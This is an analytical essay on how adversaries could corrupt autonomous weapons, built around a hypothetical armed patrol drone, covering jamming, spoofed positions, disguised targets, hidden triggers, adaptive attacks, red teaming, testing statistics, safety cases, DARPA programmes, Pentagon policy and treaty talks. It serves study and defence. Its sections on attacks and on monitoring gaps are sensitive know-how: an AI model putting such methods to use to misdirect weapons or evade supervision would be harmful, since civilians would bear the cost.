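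| Missed renewals before the missiles lock | Time the drone can stay armed after losing contact | Chance of a needless lock in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 28% |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 0.3% |

Allowing five is much better here, since it adds only 20 seconds. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the drone flies behind a hill, so needless locks would be more common than in the table.

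The drone must also confirm that it has received each order, so that the operator can tell if the stop button has failed. The Tornado's crew faced the same problem on the night the aircraft was lost. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose identification system had failed, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure and a test of the system after each take-off.

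Locking an aircraft's missiles still leaves it flying with nobody in control, and any default action it takes next can harm civilians.

| Default after losing the link | Danger to civilians | What reduces the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | A bus may have reached a target that was clear when the operator approved it | A short expiry time on each approval |
| Return to base | With a false or drifting position, the drone may fly over the town | A second source of position, and a route over empty land |
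| Land at once | It may come down on a road, and whoever finds it also finds two missiles | Landing fields chosen in advance |
| Self-destruct | Debris and explosives fall on whoever is below | A ban on self-destruction near houses, which needs an accurate position |

An adversary who can jam a drone's link can choose when its lost-link default begins. If 2 per cent of the drone's route lies over houses and the drone lands wherever it loses contact, a random link failure will bring it down among houses 2 per cent of the time. If an adversary picks the moment, the figure could approach 100 per cent. Designers should therefore judge a default by the worst place where it could start.

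For the patrol drone, returning to the depot is usually best, because the depot is always close enough to reach on inertial sensors before the drone's position estimate drifts much. If the position is already doubtful, landing in the nearest large field is safer. Self-destruction protects the drone's secrets more than it protects civilians, and giving each drone separate keys reduces the need for it.

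A one-way attack drone has no good default action when it loses contact with its operator. It usually cannot return, and landing leaves a live explosive on the ground. Continuing to a fixed target that an operator has chosen may be less dangerous than crashing at a random point, as long as the drone's navigation still works. But jamming often affects the radio link and the satellite signals together, so a drone that loses contact may also be unable to determine its position.

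### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

Armed forces are moving from human approval towards human supervision. The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg News later reviewed the text. The doctrine describes the shift to AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, and says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

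The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had likewise told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). These statements describe current practice, so they are consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. They are also promises about policy, and Lyngaas notes that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the kill chain.

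Under the doctrine, commanders must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The existing policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise that policy.

The doctrine includes plans for AI to compare data from several platforms and check whether they agree, which could help operators notice corruption. Targeting experts also suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. For the patrol drone, such a check might show that the "depot" on the operator's screen is a market. The check would have to run outside the drone, because otherwise an intruder could falsify it too.

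The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, leaving a monitor less time to object. It is also uncertain whether anyone will be monitoring. In October the GAO reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

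Keeping a human in the loop would not be enough to protect civilians, since the crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop. A policy would also have to state what the person must be able to see besides the weapon's own output, and how many seconds they must have to act on it.

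## What testing can show

An army will want the patrol drone to pass a test before putting it into service. Suppose the drone watches 3,000 civilian vehicles drive past the depot and never proposes a strike on one. It could still propose one later, because a drone that made this mistake once in 10,000 vehicles would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the test.

### The rule of three

If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually take as their upper limit the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

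(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a drone completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is 0.1 per cent, and a drone with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

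Establishing a low limit takes a long time. The last column below is based on one drone completing a trial every ten minutes, day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7 months |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 57 years |

A rate of 0.1 per cent is still high for a weapon, because a drone that observes 1,000 vehicles a day would propose about one wrongful strike a day.

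The trials also have to be independent. If the testers drive the same 30 trucks past the drone 100 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the truck, they have in effect run 30 trials. The limit is then 9.5 per cent.

### When an adversary chooses the conditions

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate across the tested conditions. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the trials and has a failure rate pᵢ, the average is Σ wᵢpᵢ. An adversary who can choose the conditions will choose the one with the highest pᵢ, and the test may have included very few trials of it.

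| Share of the 3,000 trials with the condition | Number of trials | Upper limit on the failure rate in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% |
| None | 0 | None |

Suppose low sun behind a truck confuses the classifier, and only three of the 3,000 trials took place in that light. The drone could fail more than half the time in such light and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. Low sun is rare over a year of patrols, but an adversary can wait for it. A hidden trigger that never appears in the test belongs in the last row.

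Testers can include known attacks, but an adversary can respond by inventing a new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences for classifiers. For each, the researchers looked for weaknesses that the original tests might have missed, then designed attacks to exploit them. They concluded that a convincing claim needs a strong test by someone who adapts to the defence, not that the techniques were worthless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which is about a language model, found that many academic evaluations relied on attacks that did not adapt. If the patrol drone passes 3,000 trials against last year's attack patterns, the 0.1 per cent limit applies only to those patterns.

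### When the software changes

A test result also applies only to the version tested. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armies buy equipment on a timescale of decades, but its software and AI models have to change within days or hours. They note that an update can even change the software that enforces the rules of engagement. If an army updates the patrol drone every fortnight, a three-week test can't be finished before the version being tested is replaced.

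If an update changes only the camera software, and that software is isolated from the firing circuit, earlier test results for the circuit still hold. Engineers can also run the new classifier on thousands of recorded scenes overnight. However, this cannot show what the cameras would have recorded if the updated drone had flown a different route. If developers keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on the same recordings, its scores will also overstate how well it handles new scenes.

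Sofia and colleagues propose continuous testing and want to demonstrate step-by-step certification between 2027 and 2029. Their institute offers tools for this work, so it would benefit from the proposal. They acknowledge that methods proven in civilian industry still need testing under hostile conditions.

### Comparing the evidence

An army has five main kinds of evidence to draw on, and each can reveal different kinds of corruption.

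| Evidence | Corruption of the patrol drone that it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | False positions and disguised trucks, in millions of combinations | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Field trials | The effect of jamming, spoofing and printed patterns on real sensors | Rare conditions and hidden triggers |
| Red team | Forged commands, breaches and combined attacks | Attacks the team had no time, skill or access to find |
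| Formal proof | A forbidden route from the planning program to the firing circuit | False data sent through permitted channels |
| Monitoring after deployment | A new disguise, or a trigger that someone has started to use | Everything before the first attack |

Simulation is the only practical way to run millions of trials, but the results apply to real use only where the simulator is accurate. If it misrepresents 1 per cent of real situations, the drone could fail in all of them. Three million clean runs would then support only the claim that the real failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, and more runs would not lower that limit.

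Field trials avoid this problem because the receiver, cameras and wind are real. But they are slow, and an army cannot test the most dangerous case by flying an armed drone over a crowded market. It can mark out a mock market on a firing range, though this will lack much of what makes a real one hard to recognise.

A red team's success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure is harder to interpret, even when the team has extensive access, as it did with DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter. Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. The two teams together found 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams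 are likely to find the easy flaws.

Test results also depend on how much the team knows. If it succeeds in 2 of 40 attempts without the design documents and in 30 of 40 with them, the drone's safety depends largely on secrecy, which may end when the enemy captures a drone. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise red teams for looking mostly for flaws in individual models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings interact. A team that attacked only the patrol drone's classifier would miss the forged approval and the false map.

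Formal proof is the best method for dealing with an adversary who can choose the system's inputs, because it covers every input that its assumptions allow. It works for the firing circuit's short program, but not for recognizing a farm truck, because nobody can write a complete specification of what one looks like.

Monitoring after deployment provides evidence about real adversaries, but the first evidence may be a strike on civilians. What an army can notice depends on how it groups the data. Suppose each of 200 drones observes 1,000 vehicles a day and raises about 10 false alarms. If an adversary disguises 20 trucks near one depot, the count from the drone there rises to about 30, more than six standard deviations above normal. In the fleet's total of about 2,000, the extra 20 are less than half a standard deviation, so they would go unnoticed. Someone must also establish which alarms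 were false. In approval mode, operators' refusals help identify them, but only if the operators look carefully.

### A safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. It divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Its main advantage over a set of test reports is that a reviewer can see which claims lack good evidence.

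One example is the claim that a breach of the patrol drone's planning program cannot cause an attack outside the permitted area. The case for this claim assumes that an intruder fully controls the planning program but has breached no other component.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only the firing circuit can release a missile | Inspection of the wiring |
| The circuit releases a missile only with a signed permission, at a target inside the area | Proof about the circuit's program |
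| The planner cannot alter the area, the permission or the computed position | Isolation proofs, a review of the access policy and a red team that starts with control of the planner |
| The missile flies to the target named in the permission | Inspection of its guidance channel and test firings |
| The planner cannot crash the drone outside the area | Tests of the module that takes control near the boundary |
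| The drone runs the software that the engineers examined | Signed start-up and remote attestation |
| The computed position is accurate enough | Flight trials with jamming and spoofing |

Testing should include deliberate crashes. A planner that steers an aircraft can fly it into a market without firing a missile, and the firing circuit cannot prevent this.

The design is most vulnerable to errors in the computed position. The circuit and the module at the boundary both depend on it, so one error can make both fail. The planner cannot write a false position into memory, but it chooses the route, so an intruder who controlled the planner could make the position less accurate by flying the drone where its sensors work badly. The evidence also comes from trials, and the rule of three does not limit the failure rate when an adversary chooses the conditions.

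Suppose a reviewer estimates a 10 per cent chance that the claim about position is wrong, and a 1 per cent chance for each of the other six claims. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is then at most 16 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent. Perfect evidence for the other six would lower this limit only to 10 per cent. Enough evidence about position to reduce the chance of error there to 2 per cent would lower it to 8 per cent.

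If the guards arm the drone only over the depot and a timer soon disarms it, designers can also make a narrower claim that does not rely on position data. With a limit of 60 seconds, a top speed of 30 metres per second and a missile range of one kilometre, the missiles can hit nothing more than 2.8 kilometres from the depot, so the market is out of their reach. This does not protect a farmhouse just outside the marked zone, and the drone could still crash into the market. But the case for this claim is stronger, because engineers can measure the timer, top speed and missile range it depends on.

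The manufacturer usually writes the safety case and wants the drone to pass, so an army should give the case to reviewers whose job is to find missing claims. It should also reopen the case whenever the software, the operating area or the known attacks change.

### GARD

DARPA's *GARD* describes Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, the earlier of the agency's two programmes on attacks against military AI. When the programme began, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and tests often used simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios.

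GARD's clearest results are tools for researchers, including a virtual testbed called Armory, a set of images for testing physical patches against object detectors, and sample defences to study. They also include a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, which GARD took over from an earlier project and developed further. According to DARPA, researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds.

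The quality of the defences is less clear. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools. He gave no failure rates, and the best available defence can still fail often. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

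Turek gave the example of a sticker that makes software label a tank as a school bus. Such an attack could endanger civilians indirectly, because soldiers who know the software can make this mistake have a reason to distrust it when it correctly labels a real bus.

### SABER

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole vehicles and aircraft. It does so because, according to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, so the security risks of military AI in real operations "remain largely unknown". Known attacks could work less well in battle than in a laboratory, or untried combinations of attacks could work better. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, raises the second possibility in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage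 on the battlefield* (2025).

SABER is meant to build, in two years, a red team for AI that can serve as an example for others. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage to write up the methods. Bastian told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model, although an adversary can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

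The design avoids several weaknesses of ordinary tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters. The team must also consider effects on several sensors. The programme's drone, like the patrol drone, carries a colour camera and a heat camera, so the exercises could help show whether one attack can defeat both.

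By spring 2026, SABER was awarding contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither announcement included test results. If the planning stage started in May, the exercises with drones would begin around mid-2027 and end in early 2028. Armies that field AI-equipped drones before then will not have SABER's full results.

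### The GAO review of October 2026

The GAO's survey of ten officials was part of a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI, which the GAO published on 14 October 2026. Some of the officials' projects identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports these answers:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
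| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI principles | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The six who reported risks are not necessarily responsible for the most dangerous projects. A team that looks for risks usually finds some, so the other four answers could be more worrying if those teams had not looked. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because new attacks may first appear after deployment. Still, most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

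The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and ten answers are weak evidence about the rest. Even if the GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The review's findings on staff and organisation don't depend on such a small sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

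A separate GAO report found weaknesses in the Pentagon's rules for testing weapons. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The policies for software and urgent purchases were somewhat better. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations.

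It also accepted the October review's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the division's staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative confirmed. Officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

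## Does the risk count against deployment?

No test or proof can rule out that an adversary will turn the patrol drone on civilians, so an army has to decide whether to use it with some of that risk remaining. The case against using such weapons at all runs as follows:

1. An adversary can corrupt autonomous weapons.
2. A corrupted weapon can harm civilians before anyone stops it.
3. Engineering cannot make this risk low enough, or cannot show that it has.
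4. The alternatives carry less of this risk.
5. Armies should therefore not deploy autonomous weapons.

This argument is only about corruption. Some people oppose autonomous weapons because they think no machine should decide to kill, and they would object even to a weapon that nobody could hack.

### What autonomy adds to the danger

In 2017 the chair of a United Nations expert group asked whether autonomous machines could be made foolproof against hacking. Vignard's UNIDIR paper from the same year, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, reports that industry experts' answer appears to be a clear no. An adversary can also mislead these machines without hacking them, by disguising a truck or falsifying a position.

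This claim is too broad. Every modern weapon contains software, and the crew of a bomber can receive false coordinates. If the possibility of corruption were enough to rule out a weapon, armies would have to give up most of their weapons. The argument therefore works only if autonomy makes corruption easier or its results worse, and Vignard gives several reasons why it might.

Operators who are out of contact with a weapon cannot tell whether someone has compromised it. The longer the weapon stays out, the longer an adversary has to find a flaw. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws last ten months on average before someone discovers and fixes them. If an adversary has a 1 per cent chance each week of finding and using a flaw in a sentry drone, the chance over a year is 41 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵²). But short flights help only against attacks that have to happen during the flight. An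 enemy who has captured a drone can look for flaws at leisure and use one within minutes of the next launch.

Vignard also worries that operators will get used to being surprised. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts called "non-human" and that turned out to be good. Operators who expect clever surprises are less likely to take a surprise as a sign that something is wrong. This worry seems stronger for software that plans a whole operation than for the patrol drone, which chooses between watching, alerting the guards and striking. Operators would not mistake a proposed strike on a truck with no gun for a clever move.

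Finally, autonomous systems can escalate by reacting to one another. Two booksellers' pricing programs once did this, raising the price of a textbook that normally cost less than $40 to over $23 million before anyone noticed. Vignard fears that weapons could do the same in a "flash conflict", and points out that an adversary could start one deliberately.

Most armed systems can harm civilians before anyone stops them if they are corrupted, but the number of civilians harmed varies enormously. It depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, which is large for a long-range attack drone that nobody can recall and much smaller for a patrol drone that disarms before it can reach the market.

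### How low the risk would have to be

The best support for the claim about engineering is that an army cannot measure the risk, because an adversary can choose conditions that the tests left out. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for "sufficient confidence" and for the risk of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels". It gives no figure for either, though it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds.

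But "low enough" has no meaning until someone says what the risk is compared with. Suppose that a fleet of remotely piloted drones kills 10 civilians a year through ordinary mistakes, and that an autonomous fleet would kill 7. If a corrupted update to the autonomous fleet would kill 1,000 people, and p is the chance of this happening in a year, the autonomous fleet kills fewer people on average only when

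7 + 1,000p < 10,

which means that p must be below 0.3 per cent. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 1,000 years of operating such a fleet without a corrupted update, and the adversaries would have to stay the same throughout.

Limits on the weapon change the answer more than better defences do.

| Deaths if someone corrupts the fleet | Highest acceptable chance per year | Years without corruption needed to show it |
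|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 6% | 50 |
| Fewer than 3 | Any | None |

In the last row, the army only needs to know how much damage the drones could do, not how likely corruption is. The claim that nobody can show the risk to be low enough is therefore strong for a weapon that can travel far and carry a large load, but weak for one whose hardware limits the harm it could do.

The comparison assumes that autonomy saves three lives a year, which opponents of these weapons can dispute because Arkin's hypothesis that robots can behave better in battle than humans is still unproven. If the autonomous fleet makes as many ordinary mistakes as the piloted one, no added risk of corruption is worth taking for the civilians' sake. Opponents could also object to the use of averages, since a single massacre of 1,000 people may do damage that the same number of deaths spread over a century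 would not.

### The link an enemy could jam

Vignard argues that autonomy adds vulnerabilities, but notes that some people see jamming as a reason for autonomy. If an enemy can block a drone's communications, they say, an army needs drones that can operate without them.

CSIS calls the link to the operator a "tether" and considers it the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose the link. The link also requires many people, with three to six involved in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike by one small drone. The weakness matters a great deal because drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

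Removing the link does protect a weapon from some attacks, but it makes others worse.

| Attack | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous drone with a link | Autonomous drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the link | It falls, drifts or flies home | It may carry on or disarm, depending on its design | No effect |
| Forged commands | The enemy can direct it, unless it checks signatures | The same | No effect |
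| False position | The pilot may notice | A supervisor may notice in time | Nobody notices |
| Disguised target | The disguise must fool the pilot | It must fool the software, and a supervisor who looks in time | It must fool only the software |
| Corrupted update | The enemy must add software that finds targets | The enemy can use the software already there | The same |
| Owner's order to stop | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

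Digital signatures already protect any drone against forged commands. Autonomy mainly adds resistance to jamming. This matters a lot for winning battles but less for protecting civilians, because a jammed drone usually stops working and seldom attacks the wrong people.

The drones that strayed into the Baltic states and Finland show the limits of the reply. They needed no operator in flight, but interference with their navigation still helped divert some of them. A pilot watching video of the ground might have noticed that they were off course.

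CSIS also wants a single software layer that could connect every drone the US military approves, manage millions of data feeds simultaneously and eventually choose targets itself. This layer would bring back the network that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. An intruder who gained access to the layer might be able to misdirect many types of drone at once. CSIS calls for risk assessment around the software but does not discuss what an enemy could do with it.

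### What the alternatives have to be better at

The claim that alternatives carry less risk is often true of the risk of corruption, but not necessarily of the overall risk to civilians. Nobody can hack a landmine that has no software, and false satellite signals don't affect an unguided shell. Yet landmines kill civilians for decades, and unguided shells miss. A human crew carried out the airstrikes that destroyed the hospital in Kunduz. An army that rejected autonomous weapons to protect civilians and used more artillery instead could kill more of them.

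If the claim means that other weapons carry less overall risk *to civilians*, it would support the conclusion, but the evidence on corruption cannot establish it. That would also require comparing ordinary mistakes for each weapon in each place. The argument therefore fails as a general case against deployment. It can still succeed against a particular weapon, such as an armed drone that selects people as targets and has a range of several hundred kilometres, when a remotely piloted drone with signed commands could do the same job.

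An army could also choose not to use autonomous systems at all. CSIS thinks that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from them. Russia's use of drones makes it riskier to go without them, which matters for an army that has civilians of its own to defend, but it does not make an American drone any safer for the people under it. CSIS advises gaining experience in training and exercises first, which someone who accepted the whole argument against deployment could support.

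### A ban

A News reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The risk of corruption gives this position some extra support, because a weapon built to attack people already has the sensors and software to do so, and an adversary only has to change which people it targets. The UN human rights office adds that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could get such weapons more easily.

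A ban would be hard to verify. Vignard finds it difficult to imagine states or companies letting inspectors read their code. A ban might allow the patrol drone's approval mode but not its supervised mode, and only a software setting separates the two. The owner or an intruder could switch modes in secret. To remove the danger, a ban would have to cover what the machine can do as well as how its owner promises to use it. For example, it could require a firing circuit that physically cannot release a missile without a person's signature for that target.

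The other difficulty with a ban is that the states most likely to face corrupted weapons may not sign it. If only careful armies obeyed the ban, it would first remove the weapons with the best safeguards.

### Limits on targets, area and duration

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has recommended since 2021 that states restrict the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure a human can intervene in time.

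These proposals come from concern about the law and human control, but they suit the problem of corruption well because they limit harm whatever its cause. They do this only if they are built into the machine, since an adversary has no reason to follow a rule in a manual.

Some limits also withstand attack better than others. A time limit is harder to defeat than limits on area or targets, which an attacker can evade with false position signals or painted patterns. Keeping the weapon away from civilians is the best protection, because even a completely corrupted weapon cannot hit people out of its reach.

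The patrol drone would not meet these conditions because it attacks fighters as well as vehicles, and a public road runs past the depot. Its army would have to use it in approval mode or find another way to guard the fuel. Some armies would consider the ICRC's approach too restrictive for this reason.

### National review

Some governments prefer to leave these decisions to each state. Their case is reasonable because the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, a state knows its own weapons better than any international body could, and it can change its rules faster than 128 countries can amend a treaty.

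Besides its rule on breaking off engagements, the US directive requires tests that give confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must make weapons that use AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. Before a weapon enters service, there must also be a system for detecting changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

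Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs a new review if, for example, the countermeasures it is likely to face have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised ones that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment. The patrol drone does not qualify, because it also targets fighters. It might qualify if its army restricted it to vehicles, but it could still kill a farmer whose truck an adversary had disguised as an armed one.

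The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is when an army is most likely to send out a drone it has not finished testing. Congress has since enacted a provision called "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" (described in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*), but notifying others of a waiver does not replace the review.

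Outsiders can't judge much about how well the process works, because the Pentagon has said very little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The department's separate principles for responsible AI are even weaker. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of them, told KJZZ that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

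### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House memorandum calls for the military to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended conditions.

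One clause requires the government to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. A contract can bind a supplier but not an adversary, so the government would have to rely on "other means" to stop adversaries. No drone with a radio could meet the standard literally, since anyone with a strong enough jammer can degrade it.

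Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions a week later. He asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". He also asked if the department had assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of bases and overflight rights in allied countries.

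This second question raises a motive that is easy to underrate. An enemy could gain more from using an American drone to kill civilians than from the loss of the drone, if the host country then expelled American forces. Gallego's letter offers no evidence that any state plans this. He asked the Pentagon for any assessment it had and wanted answers by 26 June.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon might have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it approved in April. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new command for drones and other autonomous systems, but mentions no new directive. The command is due to reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. Unless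 the Pentagon has privately replaced the 2023 directive, it still applies, and the new command is being set up before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which safeguards it will have to follow.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles. Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons.

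The principle shows that governments across the political divide accept corruption as a real danger. But following it only requires considering that danger, so a state could consider spoofing, decide to do nothing about it and still comply. The principle is also not legally binding.

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block it.

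The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several meetings to be cancelled. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, so its position suggests that military need is compatible with support for binding rules.

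According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the members agreed on 21 November to give an expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

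Two years is a long time in this field, so critics have reason to complain. But the group now has a mandate to draft a text, and could turn principle (f) into duties. States might agree to test weapons against spoofing, make them disarm when they lose contact, and keep records that investigators can use. Military powers would find these duties easier to accept than a ban, because the duties also protect their own troops.

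### Who answers for a hijacked attack

In a legal scenario from NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia, one side in a war redirects the other side's missile by cyber means. This raises the question of who is responsible for the harm to the people the missile hits.

Suppose the patrol drone fires at an armed pickup, and an enemy cyber unit takes over the missile and steers it into the market. The clearest reading is that the enemy has carried out its own attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and does not require the attacker to own the weapon. The enemy chose the market, so its soldiers have committed a war crime, just as they would have with their own missile.

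The case is harder if the enemy only wanted to save the pickup. It pushes the missile off course without choosing where it will land, and the missile hits a farmhouse. One could argue that this is defence and that the army that fired remains responsible, but a unit able to steer the missile into an empty field should do so, and has a poor excuse if it doesn't. It is much less to blame if it had only a second and no means of choosing. The definition also fits badly if the missile falls on the defender's own civilians, since they are not its adversary, though it still has other duties to protect them.

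A state is generally responsible for what private hackers do only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it adopts their actions as its own. Investigators may know who broke into the missile and still be unable to show that a government was behind it.

An army can share responsibility for harm its drone does to civilians even if somebody else had taken control of it. An army launching an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and using a weapon with a known, unrepaired flaw near a town may violate that duty. Much depends on what the army knew. It shares responsibility if testers had reported the flaw a year earlier and nobody fixed it, but probably doesn't if the enemy found a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed.

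Punishing individuals is harder. The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and neither the operator who approved a strike because of a falsified picture nor the engineer who left the flaw intended to hit a bus. Their state might still owe compensation, but there may be nobody on that side to put on trial.

An enemy's responsibility is less certain when it deceives an autonomous weapon without taking it over. If enemy soldiers paint a farm truck so that a patrol drone fires on it, they have arguably used the drone as their own weapon, although its owner built it, armed it and let it select targets. Such disputes will arise more often as armies leave more decisions to machines, because no operator will be able to say what they saw and why they fired.

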